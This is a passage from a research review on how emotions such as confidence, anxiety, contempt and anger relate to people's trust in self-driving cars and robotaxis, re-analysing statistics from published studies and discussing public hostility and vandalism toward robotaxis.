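Among people rating the same ride, the correlation between confidence and trust was roughly 0.65, estimated from the published figures by multiplying the coefficient by the ratio of the standard deviations. Using the coefficient from the table instead gives 0.79. The same calculation gives correlations with trust of about −0.4 for anxiety and −0.2 for hostility. One might expect a correlation of 0.65 or more if the confidence and trust questionnaires measured much the same thing, but the correlation doesn't prove that they do.

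Some evidence suggests that the factor measures more than trust. "Happy" and "grateful" had the highest loadings, both 0.88, while "confident" and "secure" were at about 0.76. Happiness is distinct from trust, since a passenger can trust a car without enjoying the ride. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis with only "happy" and "grateful". If their share were still near 47%, overlap in wording would be a poor explanation for the result.

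### Why the two studies rank the emotions differently

In Avetisyan and colleagues' 2022 online experiment, fear and contempt differed more between groups than confidence did. In the laboratory study, confidence mediated by far the largest share of the effect of the car's performance on trust. These results can both be right, partly because how much an emotion differs between groups does not determine how much of the effect it mediates. Suppose everyone who saw a crash rated their fear at 6 and everyone who saw near misses rated it at 3. Fear would distinguish the groups perfectly, but it would not vary among people who had watched the same video, so it could not explain why some of them trusted the car more than others.

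The difference in statistics is only part of the explanation. In the laboratory study, dividing each emotion's difference between the two rides by its standard deviation gives about 1.7 for confidence, 1.5 for hostility, 1.1 for anxiety and 0.3 for loneliness. Ratings averaged over several words are less noisy than ratings of single words, so the sizes of these differences can't be compared directly with those in the online experiment, but their order can. Positive feelings differed most in the laboratory but were among those that differed least online.

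The kind of failure is a likely reason. A car that hits an overturned lorry could kill its passengers, so fear is the obvious response. A car that gets stuck at roadworks while its support team makes things worse is mainly exasperating. Watching it gives people good reason to lose confidence in the company, but less reason to fear for their lives.

Seeing both rides could also have strengthened the positive feelings. People are rarely grateful when a car stops at a red light, but they might be after watching another car block the road. Participants in the online experiment saw only one video, so they had no such contrast.

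The online participants were also older. Those who had watched the crash rated the positive words 4.0 on average, compared with 3.1 among the mostly young adults who had watched the stuck car. A crash is unlikely to leave people happier than a delay, so some of the disagreement probably comes from who took part and how carefully they answered.

The laboratory result agrees with the earlier drone study, in which positive feelings correlated with trust more strongly than anxiety or hostility did. Together, the studies suggest that confidence is a better guide than fear to how much a particular person trusts the machine, although fear is a good sign that something dangerous has happened.

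### Changing the emotion directly

Several researchers have tried to change people's emotions directly to see whether this affects their trust in a machine. The results are mostly weak or mixed.

The experiment closest to self-driving cars is *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023). Forty-eight students spent 12 minutes writing about something that had made them happy, something that had made them angry, or the previous day's schedule. They then used a simulated Level 3 car while a small humanoid robot beside them described events on the road and sometimes asked them to take over. One robot was always right, and another got a third of its information wrong.

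The students' emotions had no detectable effect on their scores on a standard scale of trust in automation, or on how often they followed the robot's requests. Two individual items about emotional attachment did differ between groups. Angry students, for instance, gave an average rating of 1.3 to the idea that they would feel a sense of loss without the robot, compared with 2.4 in the neutral group. With so many items tested, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

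But the experiment could have missed a real effect of emotion, because it was poor at detecting changes in trust. Even the robots' reliability, which should matter a great deal, had no significant effect on the standard scale or on a scale of trust based on evidence of ability (p = 0.054 for the latter). The writing task also did not significantly raise happiness, and anger had fallen almost to its starting level by the end of the session.

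In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, Shirase (2026) studied happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear in people using an automated aid to screen X-ray images. She induced some of these emotions but found no significant relationship between emotion and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general tendency to trust machines strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

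Two other experiments did find effects, but complicated ones. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers study trust in autonomous products* (2020) describes an experiment in which Erin MacDonald and Ting Liao showed 63 people pictures meant to put them in a good, bad or neutral mood, then had them question a simulated smart speaker. Among people whose expectations the speaker met, both the good-mood and the bad-mood pictures led to more trust than the neutral ones. Mood made no difference among the other participants.

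Dong and Jeon (2025), in *Happiness improves perceptions and game performance in an escape room*, had 46 happy or angry students try to escape a room with a robot's help. The happy students found the robot safer and more likable, but the angry students followed its instructions more. An emotion can evidently affect how much people rely on a machine without improving their opinion of it.

These results count against the idea, which affect-as-information theory might suggest, that any passing mood affects trust. They are weaker evidence about feelings that the machine causes. A student's anger about an old quarrel isn't directed at the car, and no one in these experiments became frightened of a self-driving car after watching it fail.

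Feelings about the car are harder to manipulate, because almost anything that makes a car more frightening also gives people a reason to distrust it. Researchers could instead change how people interpret the feeling, as the interviewer did by mentioning the weather in the classic study of mood. Everyone would watch the same failed ride, but researchers would first tell a randomly chosen half that a hum in the laboratory makes many people tense. If people treat their tension as evidence against the car, those who can attribute it to the hum should trust the car more. If both halves trust the car equally, the tension is probably a by-product that doesn't affect trust.

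Researchers need a separate test of whether trust affects emotion. They could give a random half of the participants good evidence that the car is reliable, show everyone the same ride, and see whether those given the evidence feel calmer. Both tests should use trust questions that don't ask how well the car drove.

Bullock, Green and Ha warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that even experiments cannot remove every threat to conclusions about mediators. The story about the hum, for example, might make people suspicious of the researchers as well as less worried about the car. Changing the same emotion in several ways would help, since the methods are unlikely to share side effects.

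## Anxiety and fear

Fear is a response to a present danger, while anxiety is about something that may happen. A passenger who spends the evening before a ride wondering whether her robotaxi will brake in time feels anxiety. If it then brakes hard behind a lorry, she feels fear. Both can pass within minutes, whereas trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to worry about many things. A person's trait anxiety does not determine whether they feel calm or tense in a robotaxi.

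Studies of self-driving cars seldom separate fear from anxiety, but the two differed in the 2022 online experiment. People who had watched cars avoid accidents were more anxious than afraid, while those who had watched a crash were about equally anxious and afraid. This fits the distinction between the two emotions, since the danger is over after a near miss but people still worry about the next time.

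Fear and anxiety can both occur on one trip. For *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to think aloud during their first robotaxi ride, on public roads in Guangzhou. Eleven described abrupt braking, steering or lane changes, which often startled them. Others worried about things that had not happened, such as how the car would handle roadworks.

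### Anxiety before a first drive

Kraus and colleagues tested whether people who are anxious beforehand trust an automated car less. They recruited 47 people at Ulm University in Germany, 27 of them women, with an average age of 27. Participants completed questionnaires about their personality, mood and state anxiety before the researchers introduced the automated system. The state anxiety measure consisted of six statements about how participants felt at that moment.

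After a few minutes of manual practice, participants drove for about five minutes on a simulated motorway. The system overtook other vehicles by itself and handed back control once, for roadworks. A beep every minute prompted participants to put their hands on the wheel and look at the road, so their role was closer to supervising a driver-assistance system than to riding in a robotaxi. Afterwards they rated their trust in the system.

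The more anxious people had been, the less they trusted the system (a correlation of −0.40). Anxiety therefore accounted for 16% of the variation in trust. The system malfunctioned during the drive for half the participants, as part of another experiment. This probably added variation in trust unrelated to anxiety, which may have weakened the correlation.

With only 47 people, the correlation is very uncertain. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert it to a scale on which errors follow a bell curve:

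z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The correlation of −0.40 between anxiety and trust has a Fisher z of −0.424, with a standard error of 1/√(47 − 3), or 0.151. The 95% interval for z is −0.719 to −0.128, which converts to correlations from −0.62 to −0.13. Anxiety could therefore account for 2% to 38% of the variation in trust. The paper reports p < 0.001, but a correlation of this size among 47 people gives a p of about 0.005.

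General mood had no significant correlation with trust (0.23 for positive mood, −0.11 for negative mood). The data are too limited to support Kraus and colleagues' conclusion that anxiety predicts trust better than either. A test using the published correlations gives p ≈ 0.06 for the difference between anxiety (−0.40) and negative mood, and the difference between anxiety and positive mood is well within the range of chance. Hardly any participants were in a bad mood. The average negative score was 12.6 on a scale that starts at 10, which left little variation to correlate with trust.

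### Self-doubt and anxiety

Kraus and colleagues also found that people with higher self-esteem were less anxious (−0.61), as were people with higher self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to handle tasks (−0.49). People with more depressive symptoms were more anxious (0.47). They propose that people who doubt themselves expect to cope badly with an unfamiliar system, and that this makes them tense, which lowers their trust.

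The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether anxiety links these traits to trust. For self-esteem, the two paths multiply to an indirect effect of 0.25 (−0.606 × −0.413), meaning that someone whose self-esteem was one standard deviation higher had about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust through lower anxiety. The indirect effect was 0.20 for self-efficacy and −0.19 for depressive symptoms. All three were statistically significant, but their confidence intervals nearly reached zero. When the researchers put all the traits into one model, only the path from self-esteem remained significant.

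These indirect effects are probably overestimated. Each one equals the trait's correlation with anxiety multiplied by the same −0.413, the path from anxiety to trust when only mood is held constant. The models therefore seem to leave out any other path from self-esteem to trust. If we add one and recalculate from the published correlations, the path from anxiety to trust shrinks to about −0.30, which could be due to chance in a sample this small. The indirect effect of self-esteem falls to about 0.18, roughly half of its total correlation of 0.37 with trust.

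One of the 47 participants may also have had a large influence on the results. This person scored 37 for depressive symptoms, more than five standard deviations above the average of 5, and had very low self-esteem. The researchers reasonably kept the answers because they were valid. Most of the others had few symptoms, so the study provides little evidence about people with clinical depression.

### What measuring anxiety first can prove

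Measuring anxiety before the drive rules out the drive as its cause. The laboratory study by Avetisyan and colleagues, in which anxiety mediated about 18% of the effect of performance on trust, did not measure anxiety beforehand.

Distrust before the drive could still explain both the tension and the low trust afterwards. Kraus and colleagues could have checked this by controlling for trust before the drive, but their analysis used only ratings from after it. Low self-esteem could also lower both calm and trust, as the recalculation above suggests.

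It is also unclear what people were anxious about. They answered the questionnaire before hearing how the system worked, so they may have been nervous about the simulator or about researchers watching them drive. If that nervousness lowered their trust in the car, the effect had little to do with the car's merits.

### Nervous drivers and anxious people

People who are anxious about driving may also distrust self-driving cars, or they could welcome a car that takes over a task they dislike. In *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars*, Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,484 American drivers online in the summer of 2016. They asked the drivers how strongly they usually felt each of 20 emotions while driving an ordinary car, and then how risky, beneficial and trustworthy they thought self-driving cars were.

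The emotions fell into three groups: enjoyment, control (feeling attentive and alert) and negative feelings. The table shows how each group related to people's judgements after the researchers adjusted for knowledge, experience, gender and education. The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.08 means that people one standard deviation higher in negative feelings saw 0.08 standard deviations more risk.

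| Feeling while driving an ordinary car | Risk of self-driving cars | Benefit | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Enjoyment | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.07 | −0.06 | −0.04 (not significant) |

People with more negative feelings about driving saw both more risk and more benefit in self-driving cars. The higher perceived benefit conflicts with the affect heuristic, which predicts that negative feelings should raise perceived risk and lower perceived benefit. Raue and colleagues suggest that unhappy drivers may think harder about the details of the technology. A simpler explanation is that driving makes them aware of danger, and they would be glad to stop driving. Each additional point of negative feeling on a five-point scale was associated with 35% higher odds of being willing to let a child aged 13 to 17 ride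 alone in a self-driving car.

These links are all weak. The negative scale also mixes "nervous" and "scared" with "hostile" and "guilty", so it doesn't isolate anxiety. Without controlling for other differences, the researchers found that people with more negative feelings trusted self-driving cars more (a correlation of 0.21). These people tended to be newer drivers, who also trusted the technology more.

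Anxious people don't reliably distrust automated driving either. *As Long as I Don't Have to Drive Myself* (Schandl and Hudecek, 2024) describes a Chinese study by Qu, Sun and Ge in which drivers with higher trait anxiety thought automated driving systems were more reliable and were more willing to adopt them. Qu and colleagues suggested that anxious people may fear their own mistakes more than the machine's.

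Schandl and Hudecek studied 253 bus passengers in Regensburg, half of them on a self-driving bus and half on an ordinary electric one. Across all passengers, those with higher trait anxiety had a slightly stronger intention to use such buses again (a correlation of 0.14). But nearly half of this association arose because passengers on the ordinary buses were more anxious and also had a stronger intention to ride again. Among passengers on the self-driving bus, trait anxiety and intention were essentially unrelated. The study also included only people who had already boarded, so it missed anyone too anxious to try the bus.

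### Men, women and age

People who feel more fear when they imagine a self-driving car tend to be less willing to use one. Hohenberger, Spörrle and Welpe (2016), in *How and why do men and women differ in their willingness*, surveyed 1,603 people chosen to match the German population in age, sex and education. Each person read descriptions of a partially, a highly and a fully automated car. After each description, they rated how frightening the car would be and how much pleasure driving it would give them, and answered yes or no to whether they would use it today.

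Fear correlated with willingness at about −0.35, and pleasure at 0.67. The link for pleasure may be stronger partly because saying that you expect to enjoy driving a car is close to saying that you would use it.

Women's odds of saying they were willing were about 36% lower than men's. Women also expected more anxiety and less pleasure. When Hohenberger and colleagues held both feelings constant, women's odds were still 26% lower, so the feelings could explain only part of the gap. The indirect effect of gender through pleasure (−0.33) was about twice the one through anxiety (−0.16). These effects can't be converted into percentages of the gap, because effects in models of yes-or-no answers don't add up as they do in models of trust ratings.

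Women were more anxious than men, by 0.30 standard deviations at about age 33, 0.22 at 48 and 0.15 at 64. Average anxiety hardly changed with age, so the gap must have narrowed because older men were a little more anxious than younger men and older women a little less anxious than younger women. Hohenberger and colleagues had expected the gap to widen. They suggest it narrowed because men have more traumatic experiences on the road over a lifetime, but they did not ask about these. The survey compared people of different ages in a single year, 2014, so the pattern may reflect differences between generations rather than ageing. Sex accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in anxiety.

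### How anxiety could lower trust

Anxious people tend to read ambiguous events as threatening. If a car slows down at an empty junction, it may have detected a cyclist or made an error, and an anxious passenger is more likely to assume an error. Passengers do interpret the same kind of event differently. Some of the passengers Wang and colleagues accompanied said that they expected sudden manoeuvres from a robotaxi and that these did not affect their trust, while others found them frightening. If anxiety works this way, it should matter most when the car's behaviour is hard to interpret, and hardly at all when the car clearly succeeds or fails.

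Anxiety could also lower trust without changing how people see the car's behaviour. According to affect-as-information theory, people can misattribute their feelings, so they might mistake anxiety they already had for a reaction to the car. The Ulm result fits this explanation rather well, because participants were anxious before they knew anything about the system. Misattributed anxiety, unlike a biased reading of events, should lower trust even on an uneventful drive.

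A third possibility is that people are anxious because they cannot intervene, like the robotaxi user who told Deng and He that they felt helpless. Passengers on the self-driving bus in Regensburg were more afraid of giving up control than passengers on the ordinary bus (1.84 against 1.46 out of 5), although neither group could steer. Across both buses, people who felt this fear more strongly had weaker intentions to ride again (a correlation of −0.23). The fear was almost unrelated to trait anxiety (0.05), so it seems to be a specific objection to the vehicle rather than a symptom of general nervousness.

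However, in the Ulm study, locus of control (a person's belief about whether they or outside forces determine events) was not significantly linked to trust. Participants could take over at any time, so the study was a poor test of what happens when people have no control.

### Does anxiety fade with use?

If anxiety affects trust mainly because people lack experience, its influence should decline once they have some. *More Than a Feeling* describes a German laboratory study in which 28 people met a humanoid household robot. They reported their anxiety once, before the robot drove towards them, and their trust three times. Anxiety correlated with trust at −0.59 before the robot moved, −0.36 after its first approach and −0.31 after its second. This decline is probably real despite the small sample (p ≈ 0.03, calculated from the published correlations), but part of it may have arisen because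 people rated their anxiety and initial trust in the same sitting. Anxiety was also unrelated to how close people let the robot come, so a link with stated trust does not necessarily extend to behaviour.

In the robot study, initial anxiety became a worse predictor of trust, which could happen even if people stayed anxious. There is some evidence that anxiety itself also declines. Schandl and Hudecek cite a simulation study by Park, Iagnemma and Reimer in which people grew less anxious the longer they used a self-driving car. But discomfort during a ride may remain linked to trust after the first trip. Bhalla and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two in both of their simulated trips.

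The recent studies on real roads measured trust rather than anxiety, so they provide only indirect evidence about anxiety. Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, gave 16 newcomers two half-hour rides in a driverless robotaxi. Trust rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale during the first ride. It had fallen to 0.38 points above its original level by the start of the second ride, at least three days later, and was 0.59 points above that level afterwards, so most of the gain came from the first ride. Participants watched documentaries during both rides, so they may have missed moments that would have worried them.

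Trust was less steady among Wang and colleagues' passengers, who were watching the road. They rated their trust every two minutes during their first ride. It rose in 11 people, fell in one, stayed the same in two and went up and down in the other 16. Passengers can evidently gain confidence over a ride and still have moments of doubt, though two experimenters sat with each of them, which may have been reassuring.

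In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 811 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robotaxis are common. Among those who had ridden in one, 82% trusted self-driving cars to be safe, compared with 43% to 45% of people who had only encountered them as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Fewer passengers were concerned about malfunctions (45%, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists). People who already trusted the cars were presumably more likely to ride in them, so the survey can't show how much of the difference comes from riding. But passengers don't seem to be simply calmer people, because about 55% of every group were concerned about unpredictable human behaviour, and a calmer group should have worried less about that too.

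Together, these studies make it likely that a few uneventful rides reduce anxiety for most people who take them. They provide much less evidence about people who are too anxious to take a first ride. Their anxiety keeps them from the experience that might relieve it and from volunteering for studies that involve riding.

### When anxiety is useful

Someone supervising driver assistance has good reason to be a little uneasy, because the system may fail without warning. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people use such a system for five 25-minute drives in a simulator. For 22 of them, it worked almost perfectly. For the other 23, every drive included five situations that the system could not handle, and it prompted them to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning in both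 groups, and the car headed for a construction barricade.

| | Reliable system (22 people) | System with known limits (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Intervened only after passing the speed limit sign before the barricade | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barricade | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the system's limits trusted it less and reacted faster (p = 0.039). They also looked at the instrument display more often. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing these limits corrected drivers' trust and kept them attentive.

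Unease may have been part of the reason, but the researchers did not measure it. By then these drivers had also practised taking over more than 20 times, which could have made them faster however they felt. The comparison was not randomised, because the groups took part in separate studies several months apart. The second group already trusted the system less before it had driven or met any limits.

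Even a supervising driver can be too anxious. Kraus and colleagues call some anxiety a normal and adaptive reaction to risky new technology, but warn that rising anxiety may also lead to irrational and even dangerous decisions. In their view, anxiety should match the actual danger, much as trust should match what the system can do. They suggest that training for very self-assured drivers could stress the risks, since these drivers may feel too little anxiety to stay careful.

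Vigilance is less useful to a robotaxi passenger than to a supervising driver, who can brake in time. One of Wang and colleagues' participants became wary as the traffic grew more complicated and started checking the car's screen again, but could only watch. For passengers, anxiety is most useful before the ride, when they can still decide not to get in.

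## Contempt, anger and disgust

People can feel contempt, anger or disgust towards a robotaxi they never intend to ride in, because these emotions are judgements about someone or something else, whereas fear concerns danger to oneself.

### What each feeling judges

Suppose a robotaxi blocks a man's driveway and makes him late for work. If he thinks the company has wronged him, he is angry. If it happens every week and his complaints change nothing, he may stop complaining and come to feel contempt, having decided that the cars and their makers are useless. Disgust is a wish to keep away from something, such as a seat the last rider vomited on.

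Fischer and Giner-Sorolla (2016), in *Contempt*, review research on how anger and contempt toward other people differ. Both involve blaming someone for an unfair act. An angry person objects to the act and thinks the offender might change, while a contemptuous person looks down on the offender as stupid, incompetent or immoral and has given up hope of change. People tend to confront those they are angry with but ignore or exclude those they despise, and a few days later they are less likely to have made up with those they despise.

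Hutcherson and Gross (2011), in *The moral emotions*, found that contempt played a part in how people judged incompetent actions. They also found that anger, unlike contempt and disgust, depended on whether the action affected the person judging it. A pedestrian might therefore feel contempt for a robotaxi that hesitates at a junction, but become angry only if it delays her.

### Would a good safety record reduce contempt?

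Reassurance about safety may ease fear without reducing contempt, though this is only a hypothesis and probably depends on what the contempt is for. Low crash rates are evidence of competence, so they should somewhat reduce contempt for the car's driving. They should have little effect on someone who despises the company for testing its products on public streets, because that objection would stand even if the cars never crashed.

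Safety figures may also do little to reduce anger, because an angry person may already think the car is fairly safe. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that angry people judged risks more optimistically than fearful people did.

### How anger changes trust in other people

In *Feeling and Believing*, Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) ran five experiments on whether emotions affect trust in someone who did not cause them. In one, 120 people at a railway station wrote about the event that had made them happiest, saddest or angriest. They then rated how much they would trust a colleague or acquaintance, for example to repay a $40 loan. Another experiment, with 161 people, used the same method for four emotions.

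| Emotion | Who or what seems responsible | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Happiness | Nobody in particular | 5.78 |
| Sadness | Circumstances | 5.06 |
| Anger | Another person | 4.05 |
| *Experiment with four emotions* | | |
| Gratitude | Another person | 5.74 |
| Pride | Oneself | 5.12 |
| Guilt | Oneself | 5.07 |
| Anger | Another person | 4.47 |

Sadness, guilt and anger are all unpleasant, but anger lowered trust the most. Dunn and Schweitzer, building on affect-as-information theory, argue that people easily mistake anger for a feeling about the colleague they are judging, because anger is directed at somebody else. Guilt is about oneself, so it seems irrelevant to whether a colleague is honest.

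They supported this explanation with a mediation analysis, but participants rated trust before they rated who had been in control of the event. Two other experiments are more persuasive because each found a condition in which the effect disappeared. In one, 107 students watched film clips and then rated a man they had seen interviewed. Angry students trusted him less than happy ones did (4.87 against 5.44), unless they first received a message that film clips can influence emotions (5.33 against 5.39). The message left them about as angry as before, so it seems to have changed how they interpreted the anger. In the other experiment, anger lowered students' trust in people they barely knew, but not in people they knew well.

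### From people to machines

Anger may not affect trust in cars as it affects trust in people. Dunn and Schweitzer asked about promises and loans, where trust depends largely on honesty. A car can't cheat its passenger, so trust in it depends more on ability. People may also not see a car as "somebody else", in which case they would be angry at the company or at nobody. If anger does have the same effect on trust in cars, it should matter most to first-time passengers.

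There is little direct evidence. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, a similar writing task had no detectable effect on scores on the standard trust scale, though the students' anger soon faded. Studies conflict on whether anger makes people less likely to follow advice. In two experiments in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, anger about something unrelated made people less receptive to advice, but the angry students in Dong and Jeon's escape room followed the robot's instructions more than the happy ones.

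Anger can also make people take back control without distrusting the car. In *Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger*, 313 people imagined themselves in a highly automated car and rated how willing they would be to take over. They were more willing when the traffic conflicted with the goal of their trip, so a driver who switches the system off in a traffic jam may just be impatient.

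### Five emotional patterns among drivers

In *Will I start an automated driving system*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 133 drivers who had used automated driving, most of them recruited at car showrooms in the Chinese city of Hefei. The paper describes their experience as real-world Level 3 driving, but 78% had used the system on a test track. The cars included the Tesla Model 3 and the Cadillac CT6, whose systems provide only driver assistance.

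Participants recalled the drive and rated, from 1 to 5, four statements for each of ten emotions. Yu and colleagues used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and compared how willing each group was to use the system again. The last column averages the answers to the three questions about willingness.

| Group | Share of drivers | Typical feelings | Willingness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
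| Pleased or contented | 24% | Joy, interest and surprise, all above 4.3 | 4.61 |
| Emotional | 27% | Joy 3.8, but also fear 3.5 and disgust 3.2 | 4.06 |
| Fearful or angry | 10% | Fear 3.4, disgust 2.0, contempt 1.8 | 3.52 |
| Emotionless | 15% | Nearly everything close to 3 | 3.45 |
| Hostile or depressed | 21% | Sadness 4.0, fear 3.9, guilt 3.8, disgust 3.6 | 2.88 |

The paper's summary calls the least willing group the "disgust group", but these drivers were also sadder and more afraid than the group named for its fear, so their reluctance can't be attributed to disgust alone. The emotional group felt nearly as much disgust but was still keen, presumably because its members had enjoyed the drive.

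The significance tests are also unreliable. The paper reports F values of 1.1, 1.1 and 2.8 for the three questions about willingness, and only the last is significant, but either these values or the averages must be wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group with average m can have a variance of at most (5 − m)(m − 1). With groups of these sizes, the averages would therefore produce an F of at least 3.6 on every question, which would be significant.

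The correlations seem to better support separating contempt from fear. Willingness correlated with contempt at −0.46, disgust at −0.42, anger at −0.36 and fear at only −0.15, and the fear correlation could be due to chance. The gap between contempt and fear is too large to be chance (p < 0.001, calculated from the published correlations). Holding fear constant barely changes contempt's correlation with willingness (−0.45), but holding contempt constant leaves fear with almost no correlation (0.10).

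However, the survey left out people who had been too frightened to switch the system on, which would weaken any link with fear. The statements about contempt are mostly about boredom, such as "I am bored when the car takes over and starts driving". Another begins "I do not want to try it", which is close to a statement of unwillingness. The correlation may mean only that people who found the system dull did not want to use it again.

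### Why contempt is hard to isolate

Contempt is hard to isolate in studies that use the word "contemptuous", because it usually falls into one factor with scorn, resentment and hostility. One reason is that the same events provoke these emotions. Fischer and Giner-Sorolla cite a study in which nearly everyone who recalled a time they had felt contempt had also felt a great deal of anger.

Another reason is that English speakers rarely use the word "contempt". When researchers asked people to list as many emotions as they could in a minute, "anger" came up 149 times, "disgust" 27 times and "contempt" twice. In one study, people who sorted emotion words into groups put "contempt" with disgust and "scorn" with anger. A second study's participants put "contempt" with anger and "scorn" with hate. Many participants in studies of self-driving cars probably use all these words to say that they dislike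 the car.

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* provides slight evidence of this confusion. Its "believers", whose trust stayed high, gave "contemptuous" an average rating of 0.23 but gave its near-synonym "disdainful" only 0.09. "Oscillators", whose trust went up and down, were about as contemptuous as "disbelievers" (0.57 and 0.52), although contempt is meant to be a settled judgement.

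Researchers therefore cannot yet separate contempt from similar emotions with the existing data. Hostility accounts for 11.3% of the effect of performance on trust, but that figure covers all the hostility words together. Contempt's effect size after the crash video, about 0.88, is too close to those of scorn and resentment to distinguish it from them. Researchers could instead ask people whether they agree with the judgement behind each emotion, such as "the people who built this car don't know what they are doing" for contempt, or "this company has treated me unfairly" for anger.

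### Attacks on robotaxis

Some of the strongest hostility comes from people outside the car. O'Kane (2025), in *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*, reported that vandals had attacked Waymo's cars several times over the previous year, most recently that weekend in Los Angeles. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested a man in July 2026 after an attack in East Hollywood. The San Francisco Chronicle's *'They're going to kill me'* (2026) describes vandals smashing a Waymo with a rider trapped inside.

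Denver police believe that one man has egged Waymo's cars about 30 times since the service opened in September 2026. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the suspect's car was registered to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers. He may be worried about his income, but the car's registration is weak evidence of that.

The motives for attacks on self-driving cars are usually unclear. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians* (2024) attributes rock-throwing during an early Waymo trial to residents' fear and discomfort. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Waymos' lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025), thinks that the cars are "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox" and easier to attack because they don't look like people. Vandals looking for a thrill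 may not have strong feelings about robotaxis.

Fischer and Giner-Sorolla describe studies of political protest among students and among Muslims in India and Britain. Support for petitions and peaceful protests often stemmed from anger. Contempt better predicted support for violent or illegal acts, and people who felt powerless were also more likely to support such acts. These studies did not examine attacks on cars, but if the same pattern holds for robotaxis, ignoring peaceful complaints could turn anger into contempt and make vandalism more likely.

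People can have low regard for a robotaxi and still trust its driving. Some pedestrians who may have no respect for self-driving cars still risk their lives by stepping out in front of them, because they know the cars will stop. An attack on a robotaxi does not necessarily make its passenger distrust it either. One rider in SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked.

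### Blame after a crash

Anger involves blaming someone, but a robotaxi has no driver to blame. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compares reactions to simulated accidents involving self-driving cars and human drivers. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the self-driving car more and trusted it less, even though the circumstances and consequences were the same. In the sixth, they blamed the human more, apparently because a human driver was more likely to have foreseen the accident.

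*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such double standard. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. The two results could both hold if people judge each driver by what they think it should have been able to do. They would then blame a machine more than a human for missing something they expect sensors to catch, and blame the two equally when they expect the same of both.

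When a human and a machine share control of a car, people tend to blame the human for a crash. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) covers cars in which one driver, human or machine, could correct the other. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, reports that people blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Similarly, TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed drivers who were using driver assistance, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid.

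People will therefore probably be angry with the driver after a driver-assistance crash and with the company after a robotaxi crash. However, these studies measured blame, and people can hold a company responsible without being angry with it.

### Distrust of the driving and other grievances

Much of the hostility to robotaxis has little to do with how well they drive. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments that San Francisco residents sent to the state regulator between 2020 and 2023. Few of the residents mentioned having ridden in a self-driving car. A program counted the sentences containing at least two keywords for a given type of complaint.

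| Complaint | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Collisions and other dangerous situations | 76 |
| No eye contact or gestures from a driver | 76 |
| Blocked traffic and emergency vehicles | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 |
| Surveillance and privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| No public say, and profits for technology companies | 25 |
| Energy use and pollution | 21 |
| Drivers' jobs | 19 |
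| Harm to public transport, walking and cycling | 17 |
| Nobody accountable for violations | 16 |

Danger, unpredictability and the lack of eye contact account for 42% of these sentences. Most of the other complaints would remain even if the cars never hit anybody. The counts are rough, because the program found no sentences about illegal driving even though Nordhoff quotes several people who complain about it. People who write to a regulator are also likely to feel more strongly than their neighbours.

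Blocked traffic belongs in both categories because a robotaxi that stalls in front of an ambulance has driven badly and also taken up street space that people may think it should never have had. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state after Waymo's cars worsened holiday congestion. When the city held a hearing about hundreds of stalled Waymos, labour activists and ride-hailing drivers used it to air wider grievances, according to Futurism's *Revving Up*.

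Fear for jobs is nearly the opposite of distrust in the driving, because robotaxis threaten drivers' jobs only if they can drive well enough to replace them. The Star's *Robotaxis could see 'public backlash' amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) describes an analysis by Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego of answers from 4,631 American adults. About 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, according to Hoodline (2026). Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* reports that members of Safe Street Rebel, a group that disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, object to surveillance and to the loss of investment in public transport.

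A questionnaire that asks only whether people "trust self-driving cars" can mix resentment with fear. A taxi driver might answer no because he resents the company, and a nervous pedestrian because she expects the car to hit her. Separate questions about whether the car would stop for them and whether it should be on the street at all would distinguish the two.

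## Confidence, happiness and the risk of trusting too much

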